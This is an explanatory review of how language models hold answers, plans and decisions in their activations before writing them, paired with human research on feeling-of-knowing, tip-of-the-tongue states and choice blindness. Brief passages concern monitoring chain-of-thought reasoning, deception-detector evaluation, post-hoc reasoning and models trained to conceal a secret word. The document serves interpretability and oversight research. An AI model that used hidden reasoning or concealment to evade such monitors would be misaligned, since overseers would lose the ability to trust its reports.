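# Knowledge, plans and decisions inside language models before they are put into words

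## What does it mean for a language model to know something before saying it?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece comes from a large computation that the reader never sees. Researchers can record this computation, and they often find information in it about text the model has not yet written, such as an answer, an upcoming word or a choice of action. Information that is in the network but not yet in its text is a pre-verbal state.

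*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example involving rhyme. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Parts of the network that stand for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. A model could also produce a rhyming couplet by writing any sensible second line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is roughly how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had guessed the model worked.

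Whether the model knew at the line break how its line would end depends on what "before" and "know" can mean for a language model, which in turn depends on how the model works.

### How a model writes

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One version of Meta's Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool for letting non-specialists look inside a model. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers (a small model may have 32). The list at one layer, for one position in the text, is an activation. The running list at a position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. In a simplified form of the notation in Ferrando,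 Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + A(i, l) + F(i, l)

Here x(i, l) is the activation at position i after layer l. The term F comes from a feed-forward block, which works on position i alone. The term A comes from attention, which gathers information only from the previous layer's activations at position i and all earlier positions.

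The model turns the activation from its last layer into a score for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and uses them to draw one token. It adds that token to the text and runs again. A long reply takes hundreds of these runs.

In principle, only the text passes from one run to the next, but a model can still hold a plan for longer than a single token. The activations at an earlier position depend only on the text up to that position, so adding a word at the end leaves them unchanged, and attention can read them on every later run. In practice, the software stores what attention needs instead of computing it again. Whatever the network computed at the line break is therefore still available when it reaches the end of the line.

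There is a limit to this, because information moves only forward through the text and upward through the layers. Layer 20 at a later position can use what layer 19 produced earlier, but layer 5 cannot. Information can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through written text. In a model with 32 layers, a series of computations can pass through at most 32 layers before the model has to write a token, however long the document is.

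A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, uses this route. Researchers first obtained chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones before they answer or act. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer has to use this text as working memory for hard enough tasks. They add that other relevant reasoning may stay in the activations. An easy task may need no written steps, so the answer could already be available inside the network before the model writes the reasoning that appears to produce it.

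### Two senses of "before"

One step of a transformer's computation can come before another in two ways. The first is by layer, within the computation of a single token. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" without mentioning Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento".

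A language model knows a word before saying it in at least one nearly trivial sense, since the network must prepare the word somewhere just before producing it. Such knowledge can also be short-lived. The logit lens is a technique that applies the model's final scoring step to its intermediate layers, as if the model had to answer early. In the typical results Lincroft and colleagues describe, early layers often yield unrelated words, later layers converge on the answer, and a word that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the end.

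In the other sense, "before" means at an earlier position in the text. "Rabbit" was active at the line break, several words before the model wrote it. This sense is more interesting because something computed at one step has to persist and have an effect many steps later. It also raises the question of why a model would compute anything for later when training scores it only on predicting each next token.

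Wu, Morris and Levine's *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) sets out two explanations for why what a network computes at one position is useful at later ones. On the "pre-caching" hypothesis, the network computes some things because they will help later, even if they are useless now. On the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. To test these, the researchers trained "myopic" models, in which errors on later tokens could not shape what the network computed at earlier positions. On an artificial task that rewards preparation, the myopic models did far worse: in one setting their error was 1.03, against 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary language, small models of GPT-2's size did only slightly worse when myopic, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The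 gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so the result for small models is a poor guide to them, and the trend suggests that they prepare more.

Information about the future can also be present at an early position without training having put it there for later use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it does nothing. They studied how a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello came to represent squares with no bearing on the next move. Weight sharing and preparation for later predictions both contributed, and weight sharing seems to have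 contributed more.

### What such a state can be about

The words "know", "intend" and "decide" normally describe people. In this report, they describe functional states of a model, meaning states identified by the information they carry and their effects on what the model does. This usage implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers defends this kind of usage in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he proposes "generalized" versions of belief and desire that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has beliefs and desires in this sense, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also takes a functional view of belief, but warns that a model's beliefs easily change with context, and that models readily treat a description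 of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief that researchers find under one prompt may therefore be much less stable than the word "belief" suggests.

Chalmers also distinguishes stored attitudes from active ones. A sleeping person, for example, still has the stored belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a model, the counterpart of a stored attitude is information in the weights, which stay fixed as the model runs. An active judgment would show up in the activations, and pre-verbal states are of this active kind.

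A model's internal states can concern different things. A state may indicate only whether the model knows something. A person can have a similar "feeling of knowing", the sense that they would recognise a name they cannot recall. Lindsey and colleagues report signs of simple circuits that track how much the model knows.

A state may instead carry the answer itself. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this with yes-or-no questions. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the paper checks whether the activation at that final colon predicts the eventual answer, before the model has written any reasoning.

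Other internal states are about upcoming words, whether or not those words answer anything. The rabbit is one example. In a smaller one from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model has to choose between "a" and "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is". "An" is right only because the next word will be "accountant". *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this kind of planning implicit because the plan is in the activations, and reserves "explicit" for plans that a model writes out.

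Finally, a state may concern what the model will do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models choosing whether to call an external software tool. They could often predict the choice from a model's activations, in some cases before the model had generated the first token of its reasoning.

It matters which of these an experiment has found, because a signal that the model knows a name doesn't necessarily contain the name, and a word about to appear may be a wrong answer that is about to be rejected in the reasoning.

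### Present, used, settled

Discussions of these findings often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the information is present in the model's activations. Researchers usually show this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those activations. They often score it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

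A good score shows that a probe can recover the fact from the model's activations. Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that under certain conditions probes beat chance even when what they predict is meaningless noise. The prompt may also reveal the answer, so careful studies compare a probe with a text-only baseline, a predictor given the words but not the activations.

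To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's activations. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Patching means replacing an activation with one from a different run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

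A model can contain information without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could recover the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, which alone would suggest that all three plan ahead. But patching those activations redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the others, which kept relying on the word at the end of the first line.

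Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts information as a representation only if the wider system uses it in its behaviour. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also requires that the state can be wrong, and that correcting it should improve the model's performance. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter condition for planning, which is that the state must both cause the later word and shape the text that leads up to it. They don't think predicting the later word from the state is enough, because a probe could also predict the later output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and nobody would call that a plan.

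How much a model uses the information also varies. In the tool choices that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied, steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Steering the model from "rabbit" towards "mouse" worked about half the time.

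The strongest claim is that the matter is settled, meaning that nothing the model has yet to compute or write will change it. A state can be in use without being settled. At the line break in the carrot couplet, "habit" was active alongside "rabbit", and when "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote toward "habit" instead. Chance can also change the outcome, because a model that draws its tokens at random from the probabilities can pick a less likely word over a strongly favoured one.

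A probe may be able to read a model's final answer before the model writes it, even if the model hasn't settled on that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a small model puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model's reasoning named a wrong candidate, a probe for the next name was right 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, against about 19% for guessing. Accuracy for the final answer rose to 86% only one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion. That figure alone doesn't show that the model had already decided, because the probe could simply be picking up the next word. In a reasoning model working on multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer was instead easier to read than the next candidate to be named, and Han and colleagues could not identify what caused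 the reversal.

Some tool choices are readable before any reasoning starts, but other decisions become readable later. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to track a decision through the chain of thought of a model that can act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes had an AUROC of at most 0.68, statistically no better than the 0.631 of a text-only baseline. At the end, their AUROC was 0.976. The final score needs careful interpretation, because activations at the end of a chain of thought can contain information copied from the reasoning the model has just written.

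## What does research on people show about knowing before saying?

Psychologists studied the difference between knowing something and saying it long before language models existed. In the 1890s William James described the gap that a forgotten name leaves in the mind as "intensely active", because people trying to recall the name immediately reject any wrong one. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how reliable the feeling of knowing an answer is and investigated where it comes from. Others have recorded brain activity before a choice and compared its timing with when people say they chose.

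### Recognising an answer one cannot recall

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, found a way to measure how accurate the feeling of knowing is. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe his design in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*. People first try to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions (for the planet question, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter). If the feeling carries information about memory, people should recognise more of the answers they predicted they would recognise than of those they predicted they wouldn't.

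They did so in both of Hart's small experiments, which had 22 and 16 participants, and many later studies found the same. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) put 95 questions to 36 students. When students could offer no answer, they later picked the right one from four options 64% of the time if their feeling of knowing had been strong, and about 44% of the time if it had been weak. Guessing would give 25%. The students expected to do much better, estimating 92% on average for the strong-feeling questions.

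Some of the inaccuracy comes from the test itself, because people can guess correctly or rule out the other options without recognising the answer. But the feeling can also be a weaker predictor than other people's results. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) compared 168 students' own feelings with published norms showing how many other people had recalled each answer. The norms had an average correlation of 0.38 with the students' later performance, against 0.28 for the feelings. The norms were clearly better at predicting recognition, but had no advantage when students had to relearn the answers.

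The students' feelings did contain some information specific to them, since they predicted which answers a student would recognise better than other people's feelings of knowing (0.12) did. But the difficulty of each question was a better predictor than the student's own feeling.

### On the tip of the tongue

A feeling of knowing doesn't have to include any part of the answer, but people in a tip-of-the-tongue state often have part of it. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 uncommon words, such as "nepotism" and "sampan". Students who felt sure they knew a word and were about to recall it wrote down its first letter, its number of syllables and any other words that came to mind.

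The students reported 360 of these states. In 233, the researchers could identify the word the student was looking for. In the other 127, the student rejected the word the researchers read out and couldn't come up with another, so it's unclear whether there was a word to find. When the target was known, students got the first letter right 57% of the time and the number of syllables right equally often.

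When students tried to recall "sampan", a type of boat, other words came to mind. They judged some of these, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", similar in sound to the target, and others, such as "barge" and "houseboat", similar in meaning. Across all targets, the words similar in sound had the same first letter as the target in 49% of cases, compared with a rough baseline of 8% for the words similar in meaning. So the students had some access to the form of the missing word as well as its meaning.

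Some of what they got right is not evidence of such access. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, broadly replicated the findings, but accuracy varied greatly between kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state. *Examination of the letter serial position effect* reports that people who said they didn't know a word were also relatively good at guessing its last letters, partly because a word's meaning gives clues to its ending (the name of a doctrine often ends in "-ism"). Only accuracy on the first letters distinguished the tip-of-the-tongue state.

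### Where the feeling comes from

Hart explained the feeling of knowing by proposing that people have an internal monitor, which can detect that an item is in memory even when they can't retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this to a computer's file directory, which lets a user check that a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would help people decide when to keep searching. It would also explain why the feeling is usually accurate, but not why it is sometimes badly wrong.

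The psychologists Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe developed another account, in which people feel that they know an answer because the question's terms are familiar. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), by Reder and Frank Ritter, tests this with arithmetic. People practised problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each one, they quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. How often they had seen the parts of the problem predicted this judgment better than whether they knew the answer did. Discussing this work in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (2001), Koriat and Levy-Sadot note that after seeing 25 + 39, people became more likely to think that they knew 25 × 39.

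Schwartz and Metcalfe found a similar split in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992), where people saw one word of a pair and had to recall the other. Showing people the first word in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. Having them generate the second word instead of reading it improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing.

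Koriat proposes that the feeling of knowing reflects how much comes to mind when people begin to search their memory, such as a few letters or a related fact. People can't directly tell which of these fragments are correct, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too. To test this, he had 30 students memorise strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. After an 18-second distraction, they reported as many letters as they could and estimated their chance of recognising the string among eight options. For a given number of correct letters, students who also reported wrong letters generally felt surer but tended to do worse on the recognition test. The feeling was still a good guide overall, because 89% of the letters they reported were correct.

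For most questions, all three accounts predict the same thing. People who know an answer usually find the question familiar, and most of what comes to mind is right. Koriat's 1995 paper pulls these apart with deceptive questions, which mostly bring wrong answers to mind. When he asked 36 students who the first Roman emperor was, for example, 14 gave an answer and none of them said Augustus. In a second experiment, 30 new students heard 110 questions. For each, they had five seconds to estimate their chance of picking the right answer from two options. These are the results for questions that students didn't answer on the spot:

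| Type of question | Average estimate | Later correct (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brings mostly right answers to mind | 76.1% | 73.3% |
| Brings mostly wrong answers to mind | 76.4% | 43.9% |
| Brings few answers to mind | 58.7% | 45.1% |

Students did far worse on the deceptive questions than on those in the top row, but were just as confident about them. An internal monitor with direct access to memory should have detected the difference. Among the deceptive questions, greater confidence went with a slightly lower chance of being right (the correlation was −0.18, compared with +0.31 for the top row).

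Memory researchers like Koriat think this is strong evidence against direct access. It is weaker evidence against familiarity, because questions that bring many answers to mind may also tend to have familiar terms. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore varied familiarity and the amount that came to mind separately. Both strengthened the feeling of knowing, but the amount that came to mind mattered mostly when the question was familiar. The two researchers suggest that familiarity acts first and determines whether a person searches memory at all.

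One result could still favour direct access. In Koriat's first experiment, students who gave an answer were more confident when it was right (95% on average) than when it was wrong (84%). Koriat instead suggests that right answers come to mind more easily, and that people take this ease as a sign that they are right. Ease can mislead people, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes how fluent but hurried reasoning creates an illusion of being correct.

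These experiments suggest a test for any system with an internal signal that predicts whether it will answer correctly. The signal might reflect the stored answer, or only features of the question, such as how familiar its terms are or how hard most people find it. Good predictions on ordinary questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because a system is more likely to have stored the answer when the question is familiar or easy. Researchers also need to test questions with familiar terms but obscure answers, and to compare the signal with a predictor that uses only the question, as Nelson and colleagues did with their norms and as a text-only baseline does for a language model.

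Koriat's findings suggest that even a signal that reflects more than the question itself may not reflect a correct stored answer. It may instead reflect a search that has turned up wrong information.

### From a message to a spoken word

A feeling of knowing might also affect what a person does next. Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognition into an "object level", which does the remembering, and a "meta level", which keeps track of it. They call the flow of information up to the meta level monitoring, as when a person feels that they know a name. The flow back down is control, as when that feeling leads the person to keep searching for the name.

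Control is harder to demonstrate than monitoring. In the 1984 experiments by Nelson and colleagues, people who failed to produce any answer had usually searched for longer when they felt they knew it. The feeling may have kept them searching. But they reported it only afterwards, so a long search may instead have turned up more fragments and strengthened the feeling. A probe on a language model leaves the same doubt about whether the signal it detects has any effect.

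Research on speech describes in more detail what happens between having something to say and saying it. In psycholinguist Willem Levelt's influential theory, set out in *Speaking* (1989), a speaker first prepares the message they want to convey. They then choose words that fit its meaning and grammar, retrieve the sounds of those words and articulate them. These stages overlap, so people can start a sentence before they have worked out how it will end.

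On this theory, speakers can find the word they want and still fail to retrieve its sounds. Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997) found good evidence of this in Italian speakers, who could often report the grammatical gender of a word that was on the tip of their tongue. An Italian noun's gender often has little to do with its meaning, so the speakers usually couldn't have worked it out from the meaning alone. They seem to have found the word itself without all of its sounds.

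The transmission deficit hypothesis, which Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991, explains why people can't retrieve the sounds of a word they know. The connections between a word and its sounds weaken with age and when a person hasn't used the word often or recently. The word can then be active without passing on enough activation to its sounds for the person to say it. This fits several of the patterns that *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports. People have tip-of-the-tongue states about once a week, more often as they get older, and frequently with proper names. They find the word during the state about half the time.

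If weak connections are the problem, hearing part of a word should help people recall it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) note that the word's first sound is the most effective partial cue for people. They adapt this idea to test language models, giving them the first token of the right answer.

A tip-of-the-tongue state is limited evidence that someone knows a word. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define it as the feeling that one can or will remember. Someone could have that feeling about a word they never find, or about the wrong word, so psychologists check it against other evidence, such as later recall or recognition.

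### Brain activity before a choice

Early signals are harder to interpret for decisions, because there is no correct answer in memory to check them against. In the best-known study, Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move around a clock face. Afterwards, people reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the "readiness potential", a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movement.

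On average, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people said they felt the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers took this to mean that the brain decides about a third of a second before the person is aware of deciding.

Libet's result is weaker than it sounds. The readiness potential is hard to see in a single trial, so he had to average many trials, and he didn't use it to predict when anyone would move. He also selected his recordings by working backwards from movements, so they don't show how often a similar build-up occurs with no movement after it. And the time a person reports for an urge may differ from when the urge began to influence them. Global workspace theory is one account of what makes a brain state reportable, which is a separate question.

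*Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) showed that individual choices could be predicted from brain activity. People in a brain scanner pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they wanted, and used a stream of letters on a screen to report when they had decided. The researchers trained a classifier on patterns of brain activity, much as others now train probes on a language model's activations. It predicted which hand people would use about seven seconds before they said they had decided, or up to ten seconds after allowing for the scanner's delay in registering brain activity.

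But the accuracy was only about 60%, where guessing would give 50%, so the early activity predicted the choice only weakly. It might also have reflected people's previous choices rather than the coming one, because people who try to choose freely tend to fall into patterns. Lages and Jaworska (2012) showed that a classifier could reach a similar accuracy from previous choices alone.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) offer a different explanation of Libet's finding in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*. They suppose that activity related to movement drifts up and down at random, and that a person moves when it crosses a threshold. In their model, the level of activity x changes over each short time step Δt by

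(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to take part. The term kx is a leak that pulls high activity back down, and ξ is random noise, scaled by c. The push alone isn't enough to reach the threshold, so the noise largely determines when the person moves.

This model produces a readiness potential without any early decision. A movement can happen only when x is high, and because x changes gradually, it has usually been rising for a while beforehand. If researchers line up many trials at the moment of movement and average them, they see a smooth build-up. On this view, the decision happens when activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and much closer to the time people report.

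To test the model, the researchers sometimes interrupted people with a click and asked them to move as soon as they heard it. People couldn't predict the clicks, but a build-up resembling the readiness potential still preceded their fastest responses. The model predicts this if some clicks happened to arrive when activity was already near the threshold.

The model is about when people move, so it doesn't directly explain how Soon and colleagues could predict which hand people would use. But the same caution applies to their result, because a signal can make one option more likely well before the person settles on it, and a classifier that detects this leaning will do better than chance.

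### Reasons that people make up

People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision, so asking them doesn't resolve the matter. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

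In another of their studies, people memorised pairs of words, and some people's lists included "ocean" and "moon". Those people were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when the researchers later asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what would cause it, much as an outside observer would. People can still know some things about their own minds. The shoppers, for example, knew which stockings they preferred but were wrong about why.

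People can lose track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, an effect the researchers call choice blindness.

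Many participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected. Some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. The researchers found that these explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices.

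## How can a model's internal state be read before it writes?

Researchers can record a language model's internal state exactly, which they can't do for a person. Brain scans give only a blurred picture of what happens before a decision, and people are often wrong about how they reached it. In GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021, the state consists of 4,096 numbers for every token at each of 28 layers, and the hard part is working out what they mean.

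Most methods for reading a model's internal state take its activations as input and output a label, a word or a sentence. They differ in how much a researcher has to know in advance about what to look for, and in how much of the output could come from the method itself instead of the model.

### Probes

A probe is trained on labelled examples. For each task, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* took 500 training questions and labelled the activation just before the reasoning with the answer the model eventually gave. Using the correct answers as labels would have trained the probe to detect the correct answer instead of the model's choice. The researchers also randomised whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the letter.

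The simplest kind of probe, called difference of means, needs only two averages. If μ(yes) is the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and μ(no) is the mean for the others, the probe's direction is

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The score for a new activation x is its cosine with that direction:

cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Here x · w means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |x| is the length of x. The cosine is 1 if x points the same way as w, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

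Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a "yes" mean of (2, 1) and a "no" mean of (0, 1). The direction from the "no" mean to the "yes" mean is (2, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the second number has the same average for both answers. A new activation of (1.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 3 with the direction, and their lengths are about 1.58 and 2, so the cosine is 0.95 and the probe's answer is "yes". The "no" mean scores 0, not −1, so a yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off above 0. AUROC doesn't need a cut-off because it depends only on how the scores rank.

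Logistic regression is a common alternative. It learns a direction from the examples and converts the result to a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities best fit the labels. If training produced w = (2, 0) and b = −2, the activation (1.5, 0.5) would have a 73% probability of "yes". Unlike difference of means, logistic regression can learn to give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. But with thousands of numbers per activation and only hundreds of examples, it can also fit coincidences, so researchers should test it on examples left out of training.

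Both kinds of probe rely on the fact lying along a single direction in the activations, so they can miss a fact that the model represents in a more complicated way.

### Reading many positions at once

The last token before the reasoning is convenient to probe because it is the same in every example. Within a long chain of thought, nobody knows in advance which token will carry the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final multiple-choice answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from any point in their reasoning. Ordinary probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that no single token is likely to carry the answer consistently, since the model's state changes at particular tokens.

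One option is to score every token and combine the scores by a fixed rule. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several such rules, including the average, the maximum and the highest average over a sliding window. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than using the last token's score alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, because a direction that works at one position may not work at others.

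An attention probe learns which positions to use. For activations x(1) to x(T), it gives position t the weight

a(t) = e^(q · x(t)) / [e^(q · x(1)) + … + e^(q · x(T))]

and its score is the weighted sum

a(1) (v · x(1)) + … + a(T) (v · x(T))

Training sets both q, which determines how much weight each position gets, and v, which determines what the probe detects there. The weights add up to 1. If q · x is 0 at two positions and 3 at a third, the third gets 91% of the weight. For a question with four options, the probe has a separate v for each option.

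Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes on reasoning cut off at random points, so that the probes could give a running estimate as the reasoning progressed. The attention probes succeeded where the single-token probes had failed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives a general reason: each activation holds only a compressed version of the text so far, and pooling activations across positions can recover information that no single position keeps.

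An attention probe has more to learn than a plain average and sometimes performs worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found this in several tests and suggests that when examples of one class are rare, the probe has little data for learning which tokens matter.

It can also pick up an answer that the model has already written down. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues gave the same partial reasoning to another language model, which saw only the text, and asked whether the text already pointed to a final answer.

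### Readers that use the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens needs no labels, because it reuses the scoring step that the model already has. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), and tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In simplified notation, the lens computes

scores = W · norm(x)

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and W turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In effect, the lens assumes that the remaining layers would add nothing. That is less reckless than it sounds. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, its contents tend to change gradually and often stay in a similar format.

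The readings often make sense. When GPT-2 processed the words "model with 175" in a passage about its successor, the lens showed "million" as an early guess and a comma as a later one (the real text had "billion"). According to the post, activations probably also contain information that doesn't show up as scores for tokens.

With some other models the logit lens works badly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested it on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models. In more than half of the layers, its top guess was often just the token that the model had read in. One cause is that the format of the activations drifts from layer to layer. Their "tuned lens" corrects for this with a learned translation for each layer:

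scores = W · norm(Ax + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the list b so that the lens's predictions match the model's final probabilities, whether or not those are right. This limits how much the lens can add of its own, because training doesn't reward it for predicting the text better than the model does. Its readings were closer to the final output than the logit lens's in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters.

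Both lenses are designed to predict the next token, so they may not reveal a rhyme planned for the end of the line. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single activation in GPT-J-6B also contains information about later tokens. One method used a linear map from the activation to the model's later predictions, and another used patching.

In the patching version, researchers first ran the model on "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it continues with "New York City", and saved one layer's activation at "in". They then ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and replaced that layer's activation at the last token with the saved one. If the second run also produces "New York City", the saved activation was enough to make the model write the phrase after a prompt that never mentions the arena.

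The method worked best when ten artificial tokens, trained to draw the information out, replaced the unrelated prompt. The resulting reader predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it. The reader was most accurate on activations from the middle layers, whereas predictions of the next token were most accurate at the last layer. Its accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% when the model was less than 30% confident to 95% when it was more than 90% confident.

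The 48% probably overstates how much information the activation contains. When this reader predicts "York", its prompt already includes "New". The bigram baseline only roughly accounts for this, because GPT-J continues text much better than a table of word pairs does. The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. But the linear reader, which gets only the activation, also beat the baseline, so the activation contained at least some of the information.

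### Readers that answer in sentences

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of transplant into a general method. A researcher saves an activation from one run, transforms it if necessary, and inserts it into a second run with a prompt that draws out the information of interest. The logit lens, the tuned lens and Future Lens are special cases of this method.

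Other prompts allow more open-ended readings. To see how a model interprets "Alexander the Great", the researchers took the activation at the last token and inserted it into a prompt that called for a description. As they used activations from later layers, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

But the second run can add information. Suppose a researcher inserts an activation for "France" in place of X in "The capital of X is", and the model writes "Paris". The activation must have encoded France, but the model may have retrieved the capital only in the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a successful reading doesn't guarantee that the activation held all the information.

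Activation oracles are language models trained specifically to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about a model's instructions, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. A prompt to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one activation going in at each of the first three question marks. The software scales each inserted activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at that position, and adds the two:

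h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

The most telling tests require information that isn't in the text. For example, one set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It was still usually wrong, and it hadn't been trained to express doubt.

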